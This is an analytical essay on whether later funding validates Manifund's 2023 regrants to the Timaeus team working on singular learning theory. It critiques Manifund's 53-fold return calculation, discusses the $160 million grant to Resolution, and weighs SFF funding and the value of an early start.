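The bracket experiment, from the DevInterp side, came closest to testing the seventh claim. It trained 100 networks to sort strings of brackets, using correct answers instead of rewards, and all of them learned to count. This might encourage someone who believes that trainers can control what an agent comes to value, but the task and training method make it only indirect evidence.

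## Does later funding show that the early grants were well judged?

Later funding is decent evidence that Manifund's regrantors backed capable people in 2023, but weak evidence that singular learning theory (SLT) will help with alignment. Manifund calculated that its first $143,200 for the Timaeus team would have grown 53-fold if donors could own shares in a charity. That figure depends heavily on how much credit Manifund gives Timaeus for a $160 million grant to a later organisation. The early grants also helped to attract some of the later money, so later funding is a poor independent check on whether they were well judged.

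### Manifund's 2025 review

In 2025 Richardson listed the grant among three AI safety regrants he considered especially good. He called the agenda "big if true" and thought it was well planned. He also thought it was novel, because hardly anyone had applied SLT to alignment before. But he had no inside view of its chances, and the post is labelled as his "low-confidence, hot takes".

Richardson judged the project by whether it had answered the question of whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing, and did not expect major results. This is a sensible standard for a six-month test, and a clear "no" would also have met it. He concluded that the research was worth pursuing and that the team had apparently validated its key insight about the existence and significance of phase transitions. He cited as evidence numerous papers, a first conference in November 2023, and talks at OpenAI,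 Anthropic and DeepMind.

This conclusion was too strong. Papers and talks show that other researchers were interested, but by 2024 the team had stopped claiming that sharp transitions occur in larger models.

Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have raised its later funding without the regrants, but he credited the regrantors with getting it started several months sooner and with more financial security. Austin Chen added that the regrantors had played a "game of chicken" over Timaeus, because everyone thought it was obviously good but nobody knew whose budget the money should come from. If Chen is right, somebody would probably have funded Timaeus eventually, and the regrants mainly let it start sooner.

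### The 53-fold return

A year later, Manifund (2026) made a much bolder claim, in a post about the timing of donations. It imagined an impact market, in which early donors own a share of the credit for a project and can sell it to later funders. The calculation has four steps:

1. The team raised $599,700 in 2023, including the regrantors' $143,200.
2. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, which received $160 million. Manifund credits 20% of this, or $32 million, to Timaeus.
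3. $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
4. The regrantors' stake would therefore be worth 53 times what they paid, or $7.6 million. This is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting to date.

Manifund said that it treats all donations in a year as a single funding round and assumes that a charity sells the same share of its notional equity every year. The first assumption is probably unfavourable to Manifund, since a company's earliest investors usually pay a lower price than those who invest a few months later.

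The second assumption creates a problem, because selling new equity dilutes the existing owners. If the share sold each year is 20%, the $599,700 values the 2023 project at about $3 million, and the regrantors own 4.8% of it. In 2026, $32 million for another 20% values Timaeus at $160 million, which happens to equal the size of the whole grant. A 4.8% stake would be worth $7.6 million, as Manifund says. But selling 20% to new donors in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have reduced the regrantors' stake to 0.8³, or 51%, of its original size, making it worth about $3.9 million.

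The first row below is Manifund's own result. The others are not Manifund's figures, but simple variations on its calculation.

| Change to the calculation | Return | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| Credit Timaeus with four-sevenths of the grant, its share of Resolution's founding team | 152-fold | $21.8 million |
| Credit Timaeus with 5% | 13-fold | $1.9 million |
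| Count only the $108 million that is unconditional | 36-fold | Just under $5.2 million |
| Sell 20% of the equity in each of three later rounds | 27-fold | $3.9 million |
| Make the last three changes together | Nearly 5-fold | $0.7 million |

Manifund could have chosen a higher figure than 20%. It thought roughly half of the founding team came from Timaeus, and reduced the share in case Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, deserved much of the credit. But changing one assumption could overturn the claim that this one grant repays the whole programme. With Manifund's other figures unchanged, the claim fails if the charity sells more than about 12% of its equity a year.

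The amount of money available also grew, so the 53-fold return may partly reflect that growth rather than good judgment. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times as much. Dividing the 53-fold return by six to allow for this growth reduces it to about ninefold. This is only a rough adjustment, because Coefficient Giving was not among the team's funders in 2023.

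A more basic objection is that money raised is a cost. A company's share price reflects investors' hope that it will eventually earn more than it spends, while a grant to a charity reflects a funder's hope that the work will do good. If Resolution achieves nothing, the $160 million will have been wasted. Manifund's result therefore measures how well its regrantors anticipated another funder's decision.

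Manifund (2026) repeated the 53-fold figure when it asked donors to fund that year's regranting. It argued that because giving is "hits-based", a few successes can prove the value of the programme. This is reasonable for a whole portfolio, since one very good grant could make up for many failures, but it is a weaker argument that the grants were well judged. If each of Manifund's 331 grants had a 1% chance of leading to something as well funded as Resolution, the chance of at least one such success would be about 96%, even if the regrantors had no special skill. To show skill, Manifund would need to compare the projects its regrantors chose with those they turned down.

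### What the $160 million was for

Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, described it as a nonprofit that brought together Timaeus and researchers from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Two weeks later, Irving announced that it had been renamed because a startup was already using the name Sequent.

Four of the seven founders came from Timaeus: Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. The first three had been on the four-person team that applied to Manifund in 2023, which supports the regrantors' judgement of people. Murfet, whose inexperience had worried Ryan Kidd, left a tenured post to work on the theory.

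The grant says less about SLT, because it pays for much else. When they launched Sequent, the founders listed five research areas that interested them:

- Scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable, for example by having two of them debate.
- Learning theory, which includes SLT and other theories of deep learning.
- Heuristic arguments, which are about understanding what models know and estimating the chance of rare behaviour.
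- Game theory.
- Personas, the study of simple patterns underlying a model's behaviour.

They wrote that SLT "cannot itself provide the full picture". It might show developers when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour, but not what behaviour to aim for. They hoped scalable oversight would help with that.

The founders also planned to spend heavily on automation. AI models would do informal mathematics and run experiments, while experienced researchers judged which directions were promising. The founders expected most of the organisation's impact to depend on this working well. They thought it had only recently become feasible, citing the improvement in coding agents since late 2025 and recent mathematical results from AI models. The regrantors could not have assessed any of this in 2023.

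According to Resolution, the remaining $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing. Part of the $108 million base is for grants to other organisations and shared infrastructure. Coefficient Giving describes the recipient as "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving" and doesn't mention Timaeus. The omission means little because the description is one sentence in a long post, but the description gives no reason to treat the grant as a judgement of Timaeus's theory.

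The founders said they knew of no single approach that was highly likely to succeed. A funder could agree, think SLT will probably fail, and still give generously, because at least one of several approaches might succeed. For example, if five research areas each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 41%.

Timaeus's results may still have mattered. To explain why they could attract good theorists, the founders said that Murfet led one of the few alignment agendas to connect pure theory with applications in models with billions of parameters. But they also wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory, which would include Timaeus, had yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the most advanced models.

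A much smaller award is better evidence about SLT. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants, totalling $1,557,000, that Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2025. The money was for Timaeus alone, and the stated reason was that SLT might explain how training data and a model's design determine its behaviour in new situations. The team had published several papers by then, so the foundation had more to assess than the regrantors had. Even so, it said only that this understanding "could lead to valuable applications".

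### Did the later funders judge for themselves?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was Timaeus's largest supporter before Coefficient Giving became involved. SFF lists $455,000 for Timaeus in the second half of 2023, $343,000 in 2024, $276,000 in 2025 and $829,000 in 2026, a total of about $1.9 million. The last two figures include amounts that SFF marks separately. SFF relies on independent assessors and regularly changes them, so its four decisions are unlikely to reflect only one person's opinion.

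The SFF's decision to fund Timaeus, however, was probably not independent of Manifund's. Hoogland told Richardson that other funders could easily see who was backing the team and why, and that he was "pretty sure" this had played a significant role in securing money from the SFF and others. In its plans for the 2025 programme, Manifund wrote that public comments from Evan Hubinger and Kidd had likely helped Timaeus raise more from the SFF. Hoogland was thanking a funder and Manifund was promoting its programme, so both had reasons to emphasise this. But the claim is plausible, because the SFF made its grant only months after Hubinger's.

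The effect probably continued, since Timaeus opened its 2024 request by citing its "successful Manifund 2023-supported research".

A later grant can be weaker evidence that a project is good if other people's opinions influenced the funder. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the SFF would fund 60% of good projects and 20% of weak ones if it knew nothing about other funders' opinions. A grant from it would then triple the odds that a project is good, raising an even chance to 75%. If public praise from a well-known researcher increased those rates to 70% and 40%, the same grant would raise an even chance to only 64%, because praise also helps weak projects get funded.

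The more Manifund's comments helped Timaeus to raise money, the more difference its regrants made, but the weaker the later funding is as evidence that the regrantors had judged well.

If later funders ignored the comments, their support is better evidence that the early grants were well judged, but the regrants achieved less. Richardson's view that the other funding would probably have come anyway fits better with this possibility, while Hoogland's account fits better with the comments having influenced later funders. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

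Some readers of Manifund's post on timing wanted larger funders to repay early donors. In one reader's example, a small funder gives a project $50,000, and Coefficient Giving later gives it $500,000, of which $50,000 repays the small funder. Repayment would remove a small funder's reason to wait for a larger one.

Repayment could get good projects started sooner, but it would reward regrantors for predicting what large funders like. Manifund's suggestion that donors favour people with the best "returns" has the same drawback. A regrantor who found an excellent project that Coefficient Giving disliked would seem to have chosen badly.

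### Wentworth's support from the SFF

Funding for natural abstraction shows another weakness in Manifund's measure. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth and $230,000 for research led by David Lorell, his co-author on natural latents. The two recommendations total $488,000, compared with $276,000 for Timaeus in the same round.

By Manifund's formula, the $35,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave Wentworth in 2021 would now be worth about $106,000. The LTFF and the private donor it approached awarded him $85,000 in total that year, and his $258,000 in 2025 is about three times as much. By this measure, the LTFF's grant was far less successful than Manifund's.

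But most of the difference in later funding comes from how many people the work employed, not from which theory is better. Wentworth mainly needed money for his own salary, whereas Timaeus hired staff and then joined an organisation that hopes to have 40 to 80 people within two years. Judging grants by later growth in funding therefore favours research that can use more people, since a theorist who solved an important problem alone would show almost no growth.

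The 2025 grant does suggest that another group of assessors still thought Wentworth worth supporting, two years after Lawrence Chan and his co-authors published their critique. The SFF's list describes the grant as general support and gives no reasons. The assessors may have believed in the natural abstraction hypothesis or accepted Hubinger's tenure argument.

The SFF and the LTFF also shared a donor, Jaan Tallinn. He financed the SFF's 2025 grants and had given the LTFF about $2.8 million through the SFF over three rounds between 2021 and 2023.

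The SFF's 2026 list has no entry under Wentworth's name. He may not have applied or may have had other funding, so the absence is not evidence that the SFF's assessors lost confidence in him.

### What an early start is worth

The best argument for the 2023 regrants is that they sped up the work, which doesn't depend on SLT being right. Hoogland said the money let the team start months earlier than it otherwise would have. Manifund thinks this is very valuable and cites AI 2040, a forecast in which the leading company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. If three months could matter that much to AI companies, starting a safety project three months earlier could matter too.

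Coefficient Giving makes a similar argument about its own spending. It considers money that organisations receive now worth more than money they receive in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

An early start could be useful even if the theory fails, because the researchers would find this out sooner and could move to something else. They would also have learned to work together. The Timaeus founders have taken that experience into an organisation with several other lines of research.

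The value of starting three months earlier depends on whether the team's later growth also happens earlier. Suppose a team begins with 4 people and has grown to 40 by the time its work is urgently needed. If all of its growth happens three months earlier, the team gains three months of work by 40 people, or 120 person-months, but if only the first stage starts earlier, it gains three months of work by 4 people, or 12 person-months.

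For Timaeus, the smaller figure is probably closer. Its largest expansion depended on AI models that could help with mathematics, Coefficient Giving's rapid growth and Irving's decision to start a new organisation. These would not obviously have happened later if Hoogland's team had started in November 2023 instead of August. The SFF's grant also arrived that autumn, so the team would not have waited long for funding unless the regrants were what persuaded the SFF to give.

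On the other hand, the team had few other obvious funders to turn to that summer. Manifund mostly avoids inviting existing grantmakers to be regrantors, because people with easy access to other money might use its budgets for projects that would have been funded anyway. That was less of a concern while the LTFF, one of the main alternatives, was short of money.
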